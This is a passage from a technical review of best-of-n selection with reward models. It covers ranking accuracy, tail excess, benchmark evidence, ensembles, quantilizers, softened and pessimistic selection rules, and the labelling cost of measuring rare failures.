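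Low ranking accuracy doesn't always make picking the top-scoring output dangerous. In the earlier example with Gaussian errors, the reward model ranked only two-thirds of pairs correctly, but best-of-16 still cut the share of terrible outputs from 2.3% to 0.07%.

### Ranking accuracy as a warning sign

Gui and colleagues' simulations, in which reward models made larger errors on worse outputs, are a less artificial example. Better ranking delayed and reduced the decline in average quality but didn't prevent it. With the reward model that still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, average quality peaked at n = 32 and fell by 0.6 standard deviations by n = 512. With a weaker correlation between score and quality, it peaked at n = 4 and fell by 1.9 standard deviations.

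Gui and colleagues compared tail excess with ranking accuracy to see which gave better warning of trouble on real answers, using the PPE pools from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, they split the prompts into two halves. They used one half to compute the warning signs and choose a limit on n, and the other to check whether this limit beat best-of-32. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total. The limit clearly helped in nine.

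| Warning sign | Area under the ROC curve | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess in the top eighth of scores | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Low ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without using labels | 0.355 | 0.057 |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the limit helped is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Average precision measures how well sorting all cases from most to least suspicious puts the real problems first. A random ordering would score about 0.07.

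Ranking accuracy did almost as well as tail excess. The 95% interval for the difference between them includes zero for both the area (−0.003 to 0.042) and average precision (−0.015 to 0.215). Neither measure predicted the size of the improvement well.

This comparison has little power to separate the two measures. Eight of the nine positive cases came from the same set of programming problems, and every reward model with a negative tail excess also had a ranking accuracy below 54%. None of the 65 combinations resembled the invented model that ranks 98% of pairs correctly but fails among the highest scores. With only 32 answers per prompt, a defect in the top 0.1% of scores would also have been almost impossible to detect.

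The answer-only test of Tulu-3 8B shows that similar ranking accuracy can lead to different outcomes. The reward model ranked 58% of pairs correctly on MATH-500 and 57% on GSM8K. After peaking, answer accuracy fell by 6.0 points on MATH-500 but by only 0.2 points on GSM8K, which could easily be chance. On MATH-500, the answer-only format also changed the tail excess for the top 1% of scores from +5.4 points to −3.1. A developer would have seen the problem more clearly in the tail excess than in the ranking accuracy.

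#### Good predictions without guarantees

Viola used the same PPE answers to study regret, meaning how much worse best-of-32 does than always choosing the best of the 32 answers. Reward models with higher ranking accuracy usually had lower regret. The median rank correlation between ranking accuracy and low regret was 0.86 across the five tasks, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the models were instead ranked by the ordinary correlation between their scores and correctness, pooled over all prompts, the figure was only 0.64. We might expect this because the pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts.

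Yet ranking accuracy guarantees almost nothing about the regret of any one reward model. Thirty-two answers form 496 pairs. If only one answer is any good, misordering a single pair can be enough to put a worthless answer first. By Viola's formula, the largest possible regret is

(1 − ranking accuracy) × 496

on a scale where 1 means losing everything. An accuracy of 99.8% therefore rules out nothing, and limiting the loss to five points takes 99.99%. The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 69% on these tasks. Viola acknowledges that the worst case includes patterns of error that no real scorer would produce.

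PPE provides little evidence about rare bad outputs because Frick and colleagues mostly left out prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. A light screen is often meant for prompts where nearly every output is acceptable, and PPE includes few of those.

### What benchmarks predict about best-of-n

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *RewardBench 2*. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. To test whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models pick answers, they had a Tulu 3 8B model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven other test sets, which covered mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. They then took the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' benchmark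 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of the answers they picked.

That makes the benchmark useful for ruling out weak reward models. It may be less useful for identifying the best of several strong ones, because a correlation over a wide range of quality can be high even if the order near the top is unreliable. Viola calculates that with 113 candidates, no correlation below 0.987 can rule out the largest possible loss from choosing the top scorer. The test also used n = 16, where only 15% of picks come from the top 1% of scores, so it provides little evidence about defects that matter at n = 1,000.

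*RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relationship on a smaller scale. Reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains on HumanEval and MATH.

Accuracy also depends on whether the test uses pairs or lists. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *RMB*, where a reward model passes a list only if it prefers the best response to every other response. GPT-4o was right on 82% of pairs about helpfulness but only 64% of lists. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro and InternLM2-20B were almost equally accurate on pairs (66% and 67%) but got 30% and 50% of lists right. Zhou and colleagues found that results on lists tracked best-of-n performance more closely than results on pairs did, as we would expect, since best-of-n also fails if a single bad output outscores the best one.

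PPE includes best-of-32 results, so a developer doesn't need to predict them. Frick and colleagues, who were more interested in training, used nine reward models to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B and collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting models. Ranking accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted those votes better than the best-of-32 results did. Frick and colleagues suggest that measures based on best-of-32 may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

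#### Which pairs to test

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) looked at which pairs a benchmark should contain. They trained ten reward models on preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as substitutes, and measured how much of the gain from selecting with the gold model remained when they selected with a substitute. Ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results, but reward models with similar accuracy could perform quite differently.

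They then measured accuracy on outputs from different parts of the quality range. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor output was the most predictive of best-of-n results. For reinforcement learning, accuracy on pairs of an excellent and a middling output was the most predictive. They attribute this to reinforcement learning pushing harder towards high scores. The best-of-n result probably depends on n, because higher parts of the quality range matter more as n grows.

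Evidence is mixed on whether to test a reward model on outputs from the language model it will select from. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, doing so lowered the test's correlation with best-of-n results from 0.75 to 0.64. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows why it can still matter. A reward model trained on one language model's own outputs ranked 66% of pairs of those outputs correctly and 63% of pairs from a public dataset, while a reward model trained on the public dataset ranked 59% and 76% correctly. A developer relying on the public data would have chosen the second model, which was worse at ranking the outputs it would be used on. Wen and colleagues also advise using more responses per prompt, which gave better predictions for the same labelling budget.

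### Training needs more than a correct order

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that accuracy among the highest scores matters most in reinforcement learning. They analyse training with a KL penalty of strength β, assuming that quality and scores both spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the score depends only on quality. If q(u) is the true quality of outputs that score u, average quality after training is

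∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The exponential puts most of the weight on high scores, much as best-of-n does. With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained model's outputs fall in what was the top tenth of scores before training, compared with 69% for best-of-11.

According to the formula, reversing the order of the worst outputs hardly affects quality, because the trained model rarely produces them. Reversing the order of the best outputs makes quality rise and then fall as training gets stronger. A reward model that orders the top 10% of outputs correctly gets close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, even if it misgrades the rest.

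How far quality falls depends on which outputs get the top scores. If the reward model reverses the order within the top fraction c, quality approaches 1 − c as the penalty weakens. With c = 10%, the final outputs would still be better than 90% of the original outputs. Quality collapses only if the reversed region is much larger or truly bad outputs get the top scores, as in the 98% example.

They also tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Another language model added criteria after comparing two responses to the same prompt. Comparing two excellent responses worked better than comparing two good ones. On health questions, the model trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger model 22% of the time. Refining the rubrics on a good pair left that rate unchanged, while refining them on an excellent pair raised it to 27%, and using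 four comparisons of varied, excellent responses raised it to 34%. This fits the theory, although stronger responses may also have led to better criteria in general.

A perfect ranking is optimal for best-of-n, but efficient reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when likely outputs get nearly equal scores. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes it ten times longer.

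In the paper's experiments, one reward model ranked outputs exactly as the true reward did, but with much smaller gaps between scores. Training with it raised true quality more slowly than training with less accurate reward models, none of which ranked more than 66% of the language model's own outputs correctly. The advantage of an inaccurate reward model may not last, because with longer training, true quality levels off sooner under such a model and can start to fall.

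Malik and colleagues also found that their benchmark predicted results less well for reinforcement learning than for picking the best outputs. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 69 produced similar results when they came from the same model family as the language model being trained. Some high-scoring reward models built from a different starting model did much worse.

### Are extreme scores more reliable than middling ones?

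In one experiment from *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval. They grouped programs with similar scores, calculated the share of correct programs in each group, and repeated the process ten times. The shares were consistent across repetitions for high and low scores but varied more for middling ones.

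This is good news for both picking and light screening, but part of the pattern arises because shares close to 0% or 100% vary less by chance. In a group of 100 programs, the correct share typically varies by about 5 points if half are correct on average, but by only 2.2 points if 95% are.

A reward model's high-scoring outputs can also be reliably good as a group even when the model is poor at telling which of them are better. Zhang and colleagues found that, across all programs, a straight line based on the score explained 89% of the variation in correctness between groups. For best-of-n picks alone, it explained 45%. Some of that drop is inevitable because the picks' scores lie in a narrow range. High scores are also not reliable for every reward model, since several gave their highest scores on the MBPP+ programming problems to programs that were worse than average.

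### The cost of measuring rare failures

Ranking accuracy is popular partly because it takes few labels to measure. A developer can estimate it to within about five percentage points with 400 labelled pairs, but needs far more labels to measure rare failures.

If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in m cases is (1 − p)^m. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A developer who finds no failures in m cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/m. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled cases with no failures, about 47,000 with one failure, or about 63,000 with two.

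A developer can find out how many accepted outputs are bad by labeling accepted outputs. Measuring how many bad outputs the screen misses requires a collection of bad outputs, which is much harder to get. If 1% of outputs are bad, finding 30,000 of them means searching through about three million. Even the injury classifier's test set contained only 2,447 injuries. The classifier missed two of them, so the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.26%, three times the measured rate of 0.08%.

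Serious defects among the top scores take fewer labels to find, because best-of-n makes them common. With the reward model that gives the worst 1% of outputs the highest scores, a developer who labelled ten best-of-64 picks would have less than a 0.2% chance of seeing no failures. Generating those picks takes 640 outputs, but only ten need labels. The result applies only to best-of-64 and smaller values of n. A light screen doesn't make its failures more common in this way, so measuring them takes many more labels.

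The 3/m rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty outputs to each of 1,000 prompts make 30,000 cases, but if some prompts always cause a failure and the others never do, those cases give only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.01% to 0.3%. Annotators can also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one good output in 1,000 as bad, a test of 30,000 outputs will contain about 30 false alarms, and someone has to check each one before the developer can say whether the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

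## Does it help to combine screening and picking, or to pick less hard?

Combining screening and picking helps if the screen makes different errors from the scores used for picking. If both use the same scores, combining them almost never changes which output the user gets. Picking less hard protects against errors at the top of the score range, but it loses some quality when the scores there are accurate. Gui and colleagues compared a simple limit on the number of outputs sampled with a softer selection rule, and the two did about equally well. The overall benefit came from six failing cases out of 65.

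### The same scores used twice

Suppose a system draws 16 outputs, rejects those below a cut-off, and returns the highest-scoring one left. If any output passes, the top scorer passes too, so the system returns the same output as best-of-16. The cut-off matters only when all 16 fail. If the cut-off is the 10th percentile of scores for that prompt, this happens once in 10^16 attempts. In the pens example, a cut-off of 0.5 removes the two lowest-scoring answers, and the system still returns the long wrong solution.

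Combining screening and picking helps with prompts that the language model handles badly, because the system can return nothing or draw another batch when no output passes the cut-off, as it does with Rho and Lee's calibrated cut-off. But the combination can't stop a bad output that gets the top score, because that output passes any cut-off that a good output passes.

### A second scorer

A screen that uses a different reward model can remove such an output. In an invented example, 5% of outputs are bad. The reward model used for picking scores most of these in its bottom tenth, but a fifth of them (1% of all outputs) make up the entire top 1% of its scores. Before the pick, a second reward model screens the n draws, removing 80% of the bad outputs and none of the good ones. The table shows the share of returned outputs that are bad.

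| Bad outputs that the second model misses | Second screen, no picking | Screen, then best-of-16 | Screen, then best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth (independent errors) | 1.0% | 3.2% | 12.0% |
| Those that the first model overrates (shared errors) | 1.0% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| Some of those that the first model scores low | 1.0% | almost none | almost none |

If the errors are independent, 0.2% of draws are overrated bad outputs that pass the screen, so best-of-16 returns one with probability 1 − 0.998^16, or 3.2%. Without the screen, the probability would be 14.9%. But 3.2% is still three times the rate for the second screen alone, because picking the highest-scoring output favors the overrated ones that the screen missed.

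When the two models share errors, the second model catches only bad outputs that best-of-16 would have avoided anyway, and the screen doesn't help. The second model's catch rate is 80% in every row, so a developer can't use that figure to predict whether the combination will work. A better test is how many of the first model's bad picks the second model catches.

The second scorer can check the highest-scoring draw first and move down the ranking only after a rejection. This gives the same result as checking every draw, and most prompts need only one check. A developer can therefore use a model that needs much more compute for this step, or a scorer that works in a different way, such as running code instead of reading it.

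### Taking the lowest score in an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. If the system ranks outputs by the lowest score any member gives, it picks an overrated output only if every member overrates that output.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model to measure true quality. They trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They also tried using the average score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels.

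Quality showed no decline up to n = 12,500 with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did decline with the plain average when the labels were noisy. At n = 12,500, quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. A developer who already used the best n for a single reward model might gain less from switching.

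Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using human preference labels. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. On a summarisation task, best-of-n with one of the largest reward models beat an unselected summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. The lowest-score rule was generally worse than averaging, though slightly better with smaller models.

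The undetermined offset in Bradley–Terry scores is also a problem for ensembles that use their members' lowest score. If one member's scores for a prompt run two points below the others', that member nearly always gives the lowest score, so the ensemble is effectively a single model. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

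A lowest-score rule also has drawbacks when the models are good. If each of five models wrongly gives a low score to a random 5% of excellent outputs, the lowest score is wrongly low for 23% of them. The system also has to score every output five times.

#### Errors that every member shares

Suppose each of five reward models overrates 1% of outputs, and a tenth of those outputs are overrated by all five. Using the lowest of the five scores for each output then cuts the share of overrated outputs from 1% to about 0.1%. Best-of-64 returns an overrated output 6% of the time instead of 47%, but the rate is back to 47% by n = 640, so the ensemble only delays the failure.

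Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors when they used ensembles in reinforcement learning, which selects harder than best-of-n with a modest n. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data used a list format. After training, the share was roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members' scores differ usefully on borderline outputs but can all be wrong in the same way on outputs far from their training data.

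Later evidence, including some from best-of-n, supports the same conclusion. The six reward models that failed on the MBPP+ programming problems came from several developers, yet among the wrong programs, all six scored the same polished kind highest. Part of this similarity arises because they all scored the same pool of programs. The judges in Iyengar's experiment also tended to accept the same wrong MATH-500 answers.

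### Choosing at random among the top scorers

Another approach keeps the single reward model but doesn't always pick the highest-scoring output. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, works like the strict screen described earlier and picks at random from the outputs scoring in the top 1/M.

Its appeal is a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the reward model. No output becomes more than M times as likely as before, and expected cost is the sum of each output's probability times its cost. So for any cost that is never negative,

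expected cost with the rule ≤ M × expected cost with no selection

This holds even for a harm that nobody has thought to measure, but it is reassuring only if the language model rarely causes that harm to begin with.

In Sriraman and Block's practical version, the system draws N outputs, keeps the N/M (rounded up) with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. With N = 64 and M = 10, it chooses among seven. The returned output is in the top 1% of scores 9% of the time, compared with 47% for best-of-64. If N rises to 1,000 and M stays at 10, the chance of returning a top-1% output rises only to 10%, compared with almost 100% for best-of-1,000.

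If the reward model is good, this caution makes the returned outputs worse on average. They average the 94th percentile, compared with the 98th for best-of-64, although both rules need 64 draws. The rule also gives no protection if errors fill the whole top tenth. Sriraman and Block prove that their performance guarantee never worsens as N grows, but M still needs tuning. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers don't need a guarantee that holds up as N grows.

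### Softened best-of-n

Softened best-of-n draws n outputs and returns one at random, favoring higher scores. The probability of returning an output with score r is proportional to e^(λr). With λ = 0, all n are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the five answers to the pens question, ordinary best-of-5 always returns the top-scoring answer, which is wrong. Softened best-of-5 with λ = 5 returns that answer 52% of the time and a right answer 45% of the time.

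A developer then has to choose λ. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, does this with a set of outputs that have both a score and a measured true quality:

1. It converts the scores to quantiles.
2. For a given λ, it works out how often the rule would return each output.
3. Among the returned outputs, it computes the covariance between true quality and score quantile.
4. It adjusts λ until this covariance is zero.

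The covariance equals the rate at which expected quality changes with λ, so selecting harder helps while the covariance is positive and hurts once it turns negative. HedgeTune can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n by solving a similar equation. In both cases it looks for a single peak in quality, so it may choose the wrong value if quality rises and falls more than once.

The method needs true quality scores only for this calibration, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The method is the same softer rule that beat best-of-n in their test with faulty top scores. When quality rose and then fell with their small trained reward models, tuning λ kept it at its peak, but so did choosing the right n for ordinary best-of-n.

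If the reward model is good, a correctly tuned λ is large, so little is lost. But a λ chosen in advance for safety limits the average score. For example, if the scores are quantiles and λ is 10, the average returned output is at about the 90th percentile no matter how many outputs the system draws. Best-of-9 reaches the same average with nine draws.

### The pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues proposed a rule in 2025 that penalises selection for concentrating on a few outputs. It assumes that the scores are close to true quality on ordinary outputs, as measured by mean squared error. Let ε be the square root of that error, and let w be the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

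average error on returned outputs ≤ ε × √(average of w² over unselected outputs)

The square root is 1.05 for a screen that rejects the lowest-scoring tenth, 2.9 for best-of-16 and 5.7 for best-of-64. If the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, scores could overstate the quality of best-of-64 outputs by 0.57 on average.

The rule maximises the average score minus β times the average of w². Solving this gives each output a weight of

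w = (r − t) / 2β if its score r is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise

where t makes the weights average 1. It screens out everything below t, then favours higher scores in proportion to their height above t. Softened best-of-n favours them exponentially, so it presses harder on the extremes.

According to Sriraman and Block, the guarantee compares the rule with a good language model whose outputs are not too rare under the original one. In that setting, the rule achieves the best possible average quality for a given error, and more draws don't reduce that quality. Best-of-n generally falls short of it, even with the best n, but well-tuned best-of-n is also optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

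In the experiments, however, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the rule, according to Sriraman and Block. It gave either higher quality or the same quality from fewer draws. Yu and colleagues call the rule too conservative because it disfavours unusual outputs whether or not the reward model is wrong about them.

Sriraman and Block also dispute the standard for judging these methods. They prove that if the aim is to win comparisons against an unselected output, tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the pessimistic rule can do far worse than choosing from the top 1/M. This is a good reply for a developer who wants better answers overall, but a weaker one for a developer who fears rare disasters, because a catastrophic output and a slightly dull one each count as one lost comparison.

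### Four softer rules on one faulty reward model

We can compare these rules on the earlier example of a reward model that fails at the top of its score range. Average output quality is 0.4 in the lower half of its scores, 0.8 from the median to the 99th percentile, and 0.2 in the top 1%. The last column shows how high in the score range each rule reaches, which is what matters if the reward model is good throughout. Every rule except best-of-n chooses from a large pool of draws.

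| Rule | Average quality with the fault | Average score quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 0.515 | 0.985 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.759 | 0.857 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 0.740 | 0.950 |
| Softened best-of-n on quantiles, λ = 7 | 0.748 | 0.858 |
| Pessimistic rule, threshold at the median | 0.776 | 0.833 |
| Random choice from the top half | 0.788 | 0.750 |

All the softer rules repair most of the damage. Best-of-6 needs only six draws to do this. Softened selection does slightly worse, even with λ set to 7, which is close to its best value. Choosing at random from the top tenth loses the least quality if the reward model is sound. When the reward model has the fault, the two rules with a threshold at the median do best because quality jumps exactly there, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

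### Adapting to the scores of each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* chooses between softened and pessimistic selection separately for each prompt, without labels. It first rescales scores so that the maximum possible is 1, then looks at how the top K scores crowd towards that maximum, where K is about the square root of the number of draws. The measure is

κ = average over the top K of log( (1 − next score below the top K) / (1 − score) )

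If the top five of 16 scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84, then K is 4 and κ is 1.73. If the top five are 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56, κ is 0.06. A second formula, α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), converts κ into a setting α between 1 and 2. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.95 in the first example and 1.37 in the second. When α is 1, the method is the same as softened best-of-n, and when α is 2, the weights rise linearly with the score.

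The reasoning is that when many outputs score near the maximum, picking the highest gains little and carries more risk of choosing an overrated one. When high scores are rare, the method selects harder to avoid missing them.

The tests used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and everyday requests, with up to 1,024 draws. Quality under best-of-n and softened best-of-n eventually fell as n grew, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* reached higher quality than the pessimistic rule and avoided the decline. But the paper's formula for the pessimistic rule uses weights proportional to the score and has no threshold. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that version is identical to best-of-2, so if the tests used it, the pessimistic rule was easy to beat.

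A more basic weakness is that the method examines how the scores are distributed, but a reward model can produce the same distribution whether its top-scoring outputs are excellent or worthless. On the PPE answers, the spread of the highest scores poorly predicted where limiting n would help. Gui and colleagues couldn't test *Best-of-Tails* itself on those answers, because the published scores lacked the fixed maximum it requires. The paper also warns that κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 draws.

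### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues proposed a penalty, which they call caution, for outputs unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary outputs from the language model, so its prediction error is larger on unfamiliar kinds of output. The system then subtracts a multiple of this error from each output's reward score and picks the output with the highest result.

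They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K questions, then tested it on all three of their problem sets. These are the accuracies at n = 512:

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty clearly prevented most of the damage. On GSM8K, the combination also beat 79.3%, the reward model's best accuracy at any n. But on the two harder sets, returning the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model worked better than using both. The gains there therefore reflect the reward model's poor quality more than any benefit from combining the two.

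Formatting may explain some of the gain, because an output in the usual format resembles what the network was trained on and can be parsed by the automatic marking. For the laundry question, the penalty moved the wrong answer that ignored the formatting instruction from first place to 996th out of 1,000. On another question, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

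The penalty takes about as much computation as a second scoring pass. Its weight matters but doesn't need fine tuning. On GSM8K, giving the penalty 20% of the total weight raised final accuracy by only about one point, while 60% or 80% raised it by nine or ten points. A network that predicted the activations more accurately was less useful, apparently because it also predicted them well for unfamiliar outputs.

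If the reward model is good, the penalty is likely to count against excellent answers that take an unusual approach. The tests give little evidence about that loss, because they focused on a reward model that failed badly at large n. The penalty also can't catch errors on familiar outputs, such as polished but wrong programs of a kind the language model often writes.

### Limiting n with labelled outputs

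The simplest way to pick less hard is to draw fewer outputs. In their split-half test on the PPE data, Gui and colleagues kept the number of outputs drawn, n, at 32 unless outputs in the top eighth of scores were worse than average on the first half of the prompts. In that case, they lowered n to the value that gave the highest accuracy on that half.

For comparison, they tuned softened best-of-n on the same labels, using score quantiles so that the scale of the scores didn't matter. These are the gains in accuracy over best-of-32, in percentage points:

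| Combinations | Limit on n | Softened best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| The six with worse-than-average top scorers | 9.24 | 9.16 |

Neither difference between the two rules is large enough to matter in practice. The averages also imply that in the other 59 combinations, where caution wasn't needed, the limit changed almost nothing and softened selection lost only about 0.2 points per combination.

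In four of the six failing cases, the best n was 1, so most of the improvement came from not using the reward model at all. Softened best-of-n can also ignore the reward model, by setting λ to zero, but it would still draw the extra samples that a limit on n avoids.

The main drawback is the need for labels. A developer who can check a few hundred prompts with 32 answers each, as in PPE, can find failures like these six, but will miss any that appear only beyond 32 draws. A limit chosen for one language model may also be wrong for the next, as with the six failing reward models.
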